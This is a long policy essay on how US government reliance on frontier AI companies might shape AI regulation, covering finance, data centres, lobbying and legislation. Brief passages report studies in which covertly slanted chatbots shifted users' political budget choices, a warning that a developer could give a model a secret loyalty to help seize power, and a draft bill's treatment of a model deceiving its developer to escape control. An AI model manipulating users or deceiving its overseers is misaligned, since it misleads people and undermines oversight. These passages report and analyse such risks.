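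With a loan guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on a company's $100 billion loan by two percentage points, the company would save $2 billion a year, and the government would pay nothing unless the company defaulted. Shareholders would keep most of the profit if the investment went well, even though taxpayers would bear the risk of default.

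Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

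Friar's idea was closer to existing policy than the reaction suggested. In July, Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data centre projects, with loan guarantees as one possible form. In an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had asked for wider tax credits and for loans or guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain. Altman said that helping American chip factories was different from rescuing his company. The distinction is reasonable, since a factory can serve many customers, but OpenAI would still benefit from cheaper chips.

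The government seems to have kept to Sacks's position. OpenAI's payments in Ohio are to come from its revenue and investors, and the Energy Department has announced no federal guarantee for the project.

### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. One proposal was a Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) noted that the administration already held stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for the new plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half.

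In July, Altman was reported to be suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US government fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's share would be worth $42.5 billion at its $850 billion valuation. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

A public stake would let taxpayers share in profits that federal land, tax rules and research had helped create. But the government would also gain financially when it regulated the companies lightly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised this conflict of interest. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 2%, or $17 billion, a 5% stake would lose $850 million. That is a small sum for the federal government and should not decide whether a useful rule goes ahead. Sanders's 50% stake would lose $8.5 billion,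 though it would also give the government much more say over the company.

The political effect of a stake could be larger than the financial one. A president who had presented the shares as a gift to the public would be embarrassed if their price collapsed, and might try to prevent it. Officials with shares and votes would also have another way to put pressure on managers they disliked. If every leading company gave the same percentage, as Altman suggested, the government would have less reason to favour one company over its rivals.

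### Who needs whom

The companies need government. A gas plant that powers a data centre can't run without an air permit, and the data centre earns nothing without power. Voters can make those permits harder to get. After candidates who favoured limits on data centres won elections in November 2026, OpenAI discussed lowering its expected capacity for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published promises to local communities and began calling its data centres "compute campuses".

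The government, in turn, has come to rely on AI investment for economic growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. The government had raised its earlier estimate because of consumer spending and business investment, and the construction of AI infrastructure had increased that investment.

Economic growth depends on how much investment rises, so it can slow well before companies stop building. Suppose annual spending on AI infrastructure in a $30 trillion economy rises from $500 billion to $800 billion. That adds $300 billion, or 1%, to total spending. If spending then stays at $800 billion, companies are still building data centres, but this adds nothing to growth the following year. The actual effect is smaller because many chips and servers are imported, and imports do not count towards US output. If half the extra $300 billion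 went on imports, the contribution would be 0.5%.

No single company can gain much leverage by threatening to stop building data centers, because rivals might take over its sites and power contracts. But the whole industry could slow down if a rule made building them unprofitable. Officials have reason to worry about that, as they would with any large industry, such as housing.

Companies have more bargaining power over states and counties, because they can choose among them. OpenAI moved the capacity it had planned for the Abilene expansion to other places. A county that wants the construction jobs and tax revenue therefore has to compete before the company commits, but it gains power once the company has built there, because the buildings can't be moved. Local officials in Ohio may also depend on OpenAI's project much less after 2032 than they do now, because OpenAI expects it to create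 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term ones.

### Too important to fail

Some people worry that developers such as OpenAI will become so important that the government has to rescue them. OpenAI's failure would affect many other companies, because Oracle has bought chips for it, SoftBank has invested in it and is building for it, and lenders have relied on its promise to pay rent. If the $665 billion in commitments went unpaid during a general slump, the damage could spread to banks and pension funds that have nothing to do with AI. Investors who expect a rescue will also lend to the largest companies at lower rates, helping them grow even larger.

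The usual reply is that data centres outlast their first owners. When telephone companies went bankrupt after the boom of the late 1990s, other companies bought their fibre-optic cables and kept using them. In a small recent example, Microsoft took over the 0.9 GW site next to the Abilene data centre after OpenAI dropped its expansion. Federal agencies would not necessarily lose their AI tools either, since another company could buy OpenAI's models and keep ChatGPT running, or agencies could switch to Gemini or Claude.

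That reply is more convincing for the buildings than for the equipment inside them. A fully equipped site such as Abilene costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computers, while a typical empty building with power costs $9 to $11 billion. Chips and related equipment therefore make up roughly three quarters of the cost, and they lose value much faster than cables do. A new owner would get a useful building and a power supply, but the chips would perhaps be useful for only a few years.

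The timing of a developer's failure also matters. Microsoft took the Abilene site while demand was strong. In a slump, Google, Amazon and Microsoft might all have spare capacity, and nobody would want another 10 GW. Investors showed some concern in October 2026, when shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell by almost a quarter in a week and some bonds in the sector traded at distressed prices.

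Sacks was probably right that the country could do without any one developer. Rescuing OpenAI's shareholders would be hard to justify while several rivals could do the same work. The case for intervention would be much stronger if the whole industry were failing at once, and a government that had relied on AI investment for growth would find it hard to do nothing. It could still support banks, or pay to keep essential services running, without saving the companies that had borrowed too much.

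### Projects that answer to other governments

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering this kind of partnership to foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help them build local data centres and bring ChatGPT into public services. The first project was Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others.

At such a site, the companies have to satisfy two governments. The UAE controls the land, electricity and local law, while the United States controls the supply of advanced chips through export licences. American officials have the most power before the chips arrive, because they can refuse a licence or demand security measures. Afterwards they can refuse to license replacements, but they can't easily take back chips already in Abu Dhabi. Through MGX, Abu Dhabi was also to help pay for Stargate in the United States.

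Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, covering possible uses of AI in public services among other things. Neither agreement was a contract, and neither company promised to build a particular data centre. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 but later paused it because of high energy costs, and it dropped a site in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

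## How dependence could become influence over policy

Dependence on an AI company could affect officials in four ways when they write rules, bring lawsuits or decide what else to fund. The company could threaten to withdraw its service. Officials could rely on it for expertise, or hesitate to harm a business that the economy needs. The company's model could also slant the documents they work from. All of this can be lawful, and much of it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

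### Threatening to withdraw a service

For a supplier's threat to work, the government must be unable to replace the service soon. The supplier must be able to withhold the service or make it worse, and must stand to lose less by doing so than it hopes to gain. The officials who would suffer must be able to change the policy or persuade the people who can. The supplier may not have to say anything, because officials can work out for themselves what harm a dispute would do.

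In *Coordination and Lock-In*, the economists Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace this power to contracts that cover only the first of a series of purchases. They call low introductory prices followed by high ones "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. They think switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall than to lower them, but say lock-in is "seldom absolute".

The theory is about prices, but a supplier could ask for a favourable rule instead of a higher price. The early discount would then compensate the wrong people, because a one-dollar chatbot saves an agency money while a weaker safety rule harms people who never got the discount.

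The cost of switching limits the policy concessions a supplier can demand, just as it limits the prices it can charge. Suppose replacing a supplier would cost 100 agencies $5 million each, or $500 million in total. A government that valued a safety rule at $2 billion should keep the rule and pay to switch. A threat to cut off service is more serious when money can't make up for the loss, for instance if a military command would lose a tool in the middle of a war.

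A supplier can also restrict a government without threatening anything. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a company's usage policy, an update or the end of a service will narrow what a military can do in practice. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly argues that a state can keep its legal authority over a public service and still have no practicable way to change provider without disrupting the service. Both works are about a government's freedom to act. Limits on that freedom do not by themselves change how the government regulates the supplier.

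The best objection is that the government can threaten the companies too, because it regulates and prosecutes the companies it buys from. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business even though it was hard to replace. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act as a refusal to let any company's usage policy override the government's view of what is lawful. It also describes planned purchasing rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A supplier that had granted such rights could not revoke a licence during a dispute, though it might still be free to withhold its next model.

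Most other governments are in a weaker position. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other countries depend on the commercial decisions of foreign companies and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments. The argument from threats therefore applies much better to the United Kingdom or Germany than to the United States.

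### Relying on the supplier's expertise

*Regulatory capture* means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Bribery can cause it, but so can a difference in knowledge. In *Thin Political Markets*, Ramanna gives the example of accounting standards, which corporate managers understand and the public pays little attention to. Managers therefore meet almost no opposition and can shape the rules to suit themselves.

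AI companies can gain influence this way only if officials cannot check what a company tells them about its product and nobody with similar knowledge is there to object. Officials often have trouble checking. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, which safeguards to use and when to release it. It also describes voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models that relied on a classified benchmarking process, which outside experts could not examine.

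Buying a company's product adds to the risk that the company will capture its regulator, though a company can also capture a regulator that buys nothing from it. When something goes wrong, officials ask the engineers who installed the product, and they may ask the same engineers about a proposed rule. The company can see how all its government customers use the product, while each agency sees only its own use. Staff cuts like those of 2025 make the problem worse.

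AI as a whole gets more public attention than an obscure subject like accounting standards. Voters argue about data centres, and rival companies contradict one another in public. When the public is paying attention, business also gets its way less often than many people assume. American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

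Smith's finding and Ramanna's argument are compatible because they concern different kinds of issue. Together they suggest that AI companies will have little success in stopping a popular law but more in shaping its details, such as the score a model needs to pass a safety test or the kinds of failure a company must report. GSA's proposed AI clause is a technical rule of this kind, and the best-known objections to it came from suppliers and contractors.

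Open-weight models help officials a little with this problem. Government scientists can test such a model without its developer's permission and learn things that also apply to similar closed models. But they cannot learn from these tests what a company left out of its account of its own closed model.

### Hesitating to harm a company the economy needs

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in democracies because governments need economic growth to keep public support, but private companies decide whether to invest. Officials who understand this will avoid upsetting business even if nobody lobbies them. A review in The New York Review of Books praised the book for showing that business is not just another interest group like unions and churches. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same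 pattern in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

This argument holds even if the government uses no AI, as long as it wants the investment. A similar argument applies to services such as veterans' disability claims, where officials might hesitate to fine or sue a company whose model they needed.

Officials act on what they believe a rule would cost, and they may be wrong. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $3 billion of harm, and officials think there is a 5% chance that it would drive away investment worth $100 billion to the country. The expected loss is $5 billion, so they drop the rule. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and they should have kept it. Companies know the most about their own investment plans, so they can easily exaggerate the risk, and they have a motive to do so.

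*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this reasoning much further. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation. It compares this with *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their people. If AI came to produce most of a country's wealth, the government would depend more on AI profits and less on its citizens. Companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy, and favourable policy would make them richer.

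Dependence can become influence over policy without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits, and they expect such incentives to get stronger. They think this could end with humanity permanently losing control of its own institutions. The United States is a long way from that, since the federal government still raises most of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and other income. Their paper is therefore more useful here for explaining how influence could build up than for describing the US government in 2026.

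*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The success in November 2026 of candidates who wanted limits on data centres suggests that politics can interrupt that progress.

Other industries also give reason to doubt that economic importance protects a company from regulation. Banks, drug companies and carmakers matter greatly to the economy, and governments regulate them heavily. Lindblom's argument explains why officials listen to these industries and why some rules are weaker than they would otherwise be, but it does not predict that there will be no rules.

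Falling prices weaken the argument that dependence on AI services gives companies influence over policy. If the price of a given level of ability halves every year, a service that costs $1 million today will cost $125,000 in three years, and by then more companies will probably be able to provide it. Officials would then have less reason to protect any one supplier. But cheaper AI could lead agencies to hand over more work, and it doesn't reduce a government's reliance on data centre construction for economic growth.

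### The slant of the model itself

A chatbot selects what to include in a summary and which option to recommend. If those choices consistently favour one side, and officials don't correct them, the model's developer has some influence over the resulting policy. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested models on Romanian Senate bills, compares a politician who uses a model to an employer who delegates work to an assistant. The politician cannot fully check the model's work, does not know what biases it acquired in training, and has trouble telling which of several models is best.

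State and local officials use chatbots for policy work. *GovChat*, a collection of chat logs obtained through public records requests, contains 3,216 conversations from 15 jurisdictions. About 20% concerned policy analysis and 16% contracting. Some officials left value judgements to the chatbot. In March 2026, the US Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work and offered each employee a free licence for ChatGPT or Gemini, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* (2026). Senate staff who help write AI legislation can therefore draft it with products from the companies it would regulate.

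Ministers also use chatbots, but it is hard to find out how. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often spends one to two hours a day using AI, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. When Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, asked for the minister's prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

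#### Experiments on slanted models

Several experiments have tested whether a slanted model can change people's judgements. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Each participant acted as a city mayor and divided leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their budget with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could revise it. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed some copies of the chatbot to lean liberal or conservative. A control group used a neutral version.

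| Change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved towards the chatbot's politics and away from their own party's, though the Republicans' change on veterans could be due to chance. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. In a second task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, and many again shifted towards its view. An official who has to write a briefing on an unfamiliar topic by the end of the day is in a similar position.

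AI suggestions can also influence people's views while they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some used an AI tool that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Afterwards, their views were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. About three quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and warning people about the bias made no difference.

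Warnings did weaken a chatbot's influence in another experiment, though most of the effect remained. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot argued against misconceptions that participants held, and their belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first told participants that the chatbot was politically biased, belief fell by 0.86 to 0.93 points, about a quarter less. Perhaps people resist an argument more easily than a suggestion inserted into their own sentence.

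Effects are smaller when people only read a message. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written arguments typically moved support for a policy by 2 to 4 points out of 100, about as much as arguments written by ordinary people.

#### How far the results apply to officials

These experiments are good evidence that a deliberate slant can move members of the public in a single session. They are weaker evidence about officials, who usually know their subject and have to defend their work to colleagues and lawyers. In a study of older decision algorithms, 1,345 civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. But the study was done soon after a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which had probably made the participants wary.

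Colleagues who review a draft should remove some of the slant. Suppose a model shifts a draft budget by 6 percentage points and two reviewers each correct half of what remains. The final budget is off by 1.5 points. If the reviewers use the same model to check the draft and each correct only a fifth of what remains, it is off by almost 4 points. A small error in one document may not matter, but thousands of officials using the same model could all err in the same direction.

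The experiments also tested partisan slants, not whether a model favours its maker. A chatbot that leads people to move money from schools to police changes policy without helping OpenAI or Google. For a supplier to gain influence, its model would have to favour the supplier's interests, for example by making the case against AI liability sound stronger than it is.

Chatbots may mostly reinforce what officials already want. Marsh describes small tests in which researchers told a model which German party's politician a briefing was for. Changing the politician could reverse the model's assessment of the same evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. A model that adjusts its assessments to suit officials leads to bad policy, but it gives its developer little control over that policy.

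The government can also influence the models. President Trump's 2025 order on ideological bias sets requirements for the models agencies buy, so suppliers that want federal customers have a reason to train their models to meet them. If a civil servant drafts a document with one of these models, any slant in the draft might then come from the White House. Agencies could reduce the slant by adjusting an open-weight model themselves or by comparing several models, though models trained on similar text may share faults.

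A company could also deliberately bias its model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that a developer might give a model a secret loyalty to a person or small group, who could then use it to seize power. They focus on illegal and usually sudden seizures of power, so they say little about gradual, lawful influence. But the risk of secret loyalties is another reason for agencies not to rely on a single developer for their most sensitive work.

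### Competing companies with shared interests

The most general objection to these arguments is that a company that made demands could lose customers to competitors, as Anthropic lost the Pentagon to OpenAI.

Competition protects the government much less when a rule affects every supplier. In a contract dispute, a rival gains by accepting the terms that another company refused. If a liability law would cost each of five companies $1 billion, none can win customers by accepting it, and all five have a reason to oppose it. Even if the companies don't coordinate, officials who ask each one separately will hear the same warning five times and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

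The companies' interests sometimes differ, though. A large company may welcome an expensive safety test that a smaller competitor can't afford, and a company that publishes open-weight models will oppose rules that rivals with closed models can accept. Officials will get the most one-sided advice on subjects where all the companies agree.

Another reply is that the number of companies in the market overstates the government's options. Only suppliers that have passed the security process can replace one another quickly, and early in 2026 the Pentagon's main targeting system had a single language model. British local councils have a similar problem. Officials interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) said there were very few specialist suppliers and that they were slow to add the features councils asked for. Customers have to adapt to what such a supplier offers, even though it is not threatening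 them.

Free products can also leave a government with fewer alternatives. The British government had its own chatbot, Redbox, which Marsh reports had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft had made Copilot Chat free to many departments. Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government controlled only the software around them. Still, a department can change models more easily when it has its own software, as the State Department could with StateChat.

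Open-weight models are probably the strongest answer to the problem of a few suppliers with shared interests, but their value depends on how well they do each task. An older open model might be good enough to summarise letters, but a cyber defence team that needs the best available model would still have to buy from a frontier company.

### Evidence that would settle the question

| Possible cause of influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
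|---|---|---|
| Threats | Agencies with one approved model concede more than agencies with several | Both kinds of agency refuse the same demands |
| Expertise | Final rules match company submissions most closely on points that nobody else commented on | Government tests often contradict the companies and change the rules |
| Fear of economic harm | Officials soften AI rules when growth is weak or a large data centre is at stake | Rules depend little on growth or local investment |
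| Model slant | A model is kinder to its own maker than rival models are | Drafts written with and without AI take similar positions |

Researchers could test for slant fairly cheaply. They could ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to summarise the case for a rule that would hurt one of the four companies, and have experts rate the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Because all four models might favour the industry as a whole, the experts should also rate summaries written by people who did not use AI.

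Past changes of supplier could also help show whether a model's slant affects government documents. If it does, State Department documents should have changed after the department moved from Claude to GPT-4.1, and Pentagon documents after ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. Only the departments have the drafts, so they or their inspectors general would have to do the study.

The influence of dependence is hardest to separate from that of officials' political beliefs, because the Trump administration would probably have regulated lightly anyway. A much better test would be a president who took office promising strict rules while agencies relied heavily on AI. If that president weakened the rules after agencies warned that they could not work without a supplier, dependence would be the likely explanation. If the rules went through and the suppliers kept selling to the government, the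 fear of losing them would look exaggerated.

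## What the companies asked of Washington and what they got

In 2025 and 2026, the companies that agencies relied on most did not consistently get more of what they wanted. They should have if agencies' need for AI gave suppliers influence over policy. AI companies as a group got quicker permits and more federal customers, which the Trump administration wanted anyway. They failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. They disagreed with one another about chip exports and testing models before release, so any decision on either issue would have disappointed some of them.

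| Issue | What companies wanted | What the government had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal use of AI | All wanted more | Bought widely from August 2025 |
| State AI laws | OpenAI and Google wanted one federal standard; Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | The Senate rejected the ban; no override is law |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted freedom to train on protected works | Left the question to the courts |
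| Chip sales to China | Nvidia wanted more; Anthropic wanted fewer | Allowed sales of a more powerful chip |
| Testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic backed a voluntary scheme; Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it | Adopted the scheme with a shorter access period |
| Loan guarantees | OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea, then withdrew it | Ruled out a bailout |

### Requests for the AI Action Plan

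In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI rules, faster security approval for AI products sold to agencies, and a right to train models on copyrighted material. Google made similar requests on state laws and copyright, and complained that President Biden's chip export rules burdened American cloud companies. Anthropic asked for government testing of powerful models, tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. All three urged the government to use more AI.

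The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for faster permits, more federal use of AI and continued government evaluation of frontier models. It did not settle whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and it could not override state AI laws because that requires an act of Congress.

Of the companies' requests, OpenAI's request for faster approval most closely matches what the government did. FedRAMP opened its quicker route for chatbots that August, though Biden's officials had promised something similar before OpenAI asked.

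Ideology is a simpler explanation for the plan than the government's dependence on the companies' products, which can't explain much of the plan because most of the companies' federal sales came after it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration that wanted to win a race against China and treated regulation as an obstacle.

### The attempts to override state laws

States have passed most of America's AI laws, and a company that sells nationwide may have to follow many different state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

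Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill in December without one. The final version included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

That month Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept burdensome ones. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* describes a split over the order between Silicon Valley Republicans and the populists in Trump's movement. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law. CSIS noted that states kept legislating in the meantime.

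In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the next attempt with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling the risks of their most advanced models, ArcaMax reported.

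The draft was stricter than the California and New York laws in some ways and looser in others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that an event could count as a "critical safety incident" under the draft even if nobody was harmed. But unlike the state laws, the draft's definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

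Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said it did too little to justify overriding the states. In July the sponsors introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As of December, none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

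The proposed override shrank from ten years to three and then disappeared from the leading proposals. Over roughly the same period, GSA's count of federal employees with access to AI under its deals rose to 3.5 million. If dependence had given the companies influence over Congress, an override should have become easier to get. Dependence may have given them some influence that growing public hostility to AI outweighed.

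### Chip exports

Nvidia wanted to export chips to more countries, including China, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. OpenAI wanted easier exports to friendly countries but not to China.

Nvidia mostly got what it asked for. The Trump administration dropped Biden's worldwide export rule in May 2025, and in December it decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Trump said the government would take 25% of the revenue from those sales.

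What the companies supplied to agencies explains little of this. Anthropic, not Nvidia, was selling a model to agencies, and its side lost. Agencies depend on Nvidia indirectly, because its chips run many of the models they use, but they would not lose those chips if the government refused to let Nvidia sell others to China. Nvidia's importance to the stock market and American investment probably mattered more, along with the argument that China would build its own chips sooner if it could not buy Nvidia's.

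Nvidia's position had weakened by December 2026. Members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at House and Senate hearings about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expected more hearings and thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely.

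### Testing models before release

The clearest account of companies changing a federal decision concerns an order on testing AI models. In spring 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. The White House drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to such models. Officials negotiated the wording for weeks and briefed the leading companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026).

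On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next day, then called it off hours before it was due to start. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to cancel by appealing to officials who wanted AI to advance quickly, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

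*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls it remarkable that a few late calls could stop an order with no mandatory powers. But a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Both explanations are probably right, since calls work best when the president already wants to agree. But the accounts in Semafor and Axios rely on anonymous sources, who may have exaggerated their own side's role.

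Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

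The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final text allows up to 30. Companies can also decline to take part at all, which makes the length of the period less important.

The size of each company's government business does not explain which companies got their way. Zuckerberg's Meta had no model in GSA's current price table, yet he helped stop an order that OpenAI supported. Musk's xAI sold to agencies, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk, the former head of DOGE, and Sacks, a former White House adviser, had personal ties to the administration.

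The government's need for the models may still have affected the design of the order. Besides providing for testing, the order directs officials to help agencies, states, rural hospitals and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government that wants early access to a company's best model has a reason to request it rather than demand it. But the same need also gives officials a reason for closer scrutiny, because the government gets early access to a model by designating it "covered". An agency that wanted to use new models would therefore have an incentive to cover more of them.

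The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and judge which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by then. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials favoured a supplier or its customers.

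The voluntary system became stricter. Two weeks after the signing, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, said the administration's priority seemed to be "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). By December, Hashim and colleagues thought a bill requiring official approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If they are right, the companies faced something close to a licensing requirement in practice, although the order did not contain one.

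### Self-regulation and the September accord

Officials also considered letting the industry supervise itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would oversee the developers of the most advanced models. The plan stalled in August 2026.

On 29 September the White House instead announced an accord with the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), but in December the companies and the administration agreed dates for four of its goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are to hire outside safety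 auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

The accord is close to what companies that dislike regulation would have chosen. Robles reported that the vice president praised a preference for cooperation over regulation at the announcement, and the accord fits that preference too. All six companies got the same light terms, even though Nvidia doesn't sell agencies a chatbot and Anthropic was barred from Pentagon work. The terms were therefore probably not a reward for supplying the government.

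### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has moved towards stricter rules than the White House has. The three main proposals, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests models | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
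| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grew. The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

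Some of the companies wanted legislation too. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop. He suspected that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concerns about safety.

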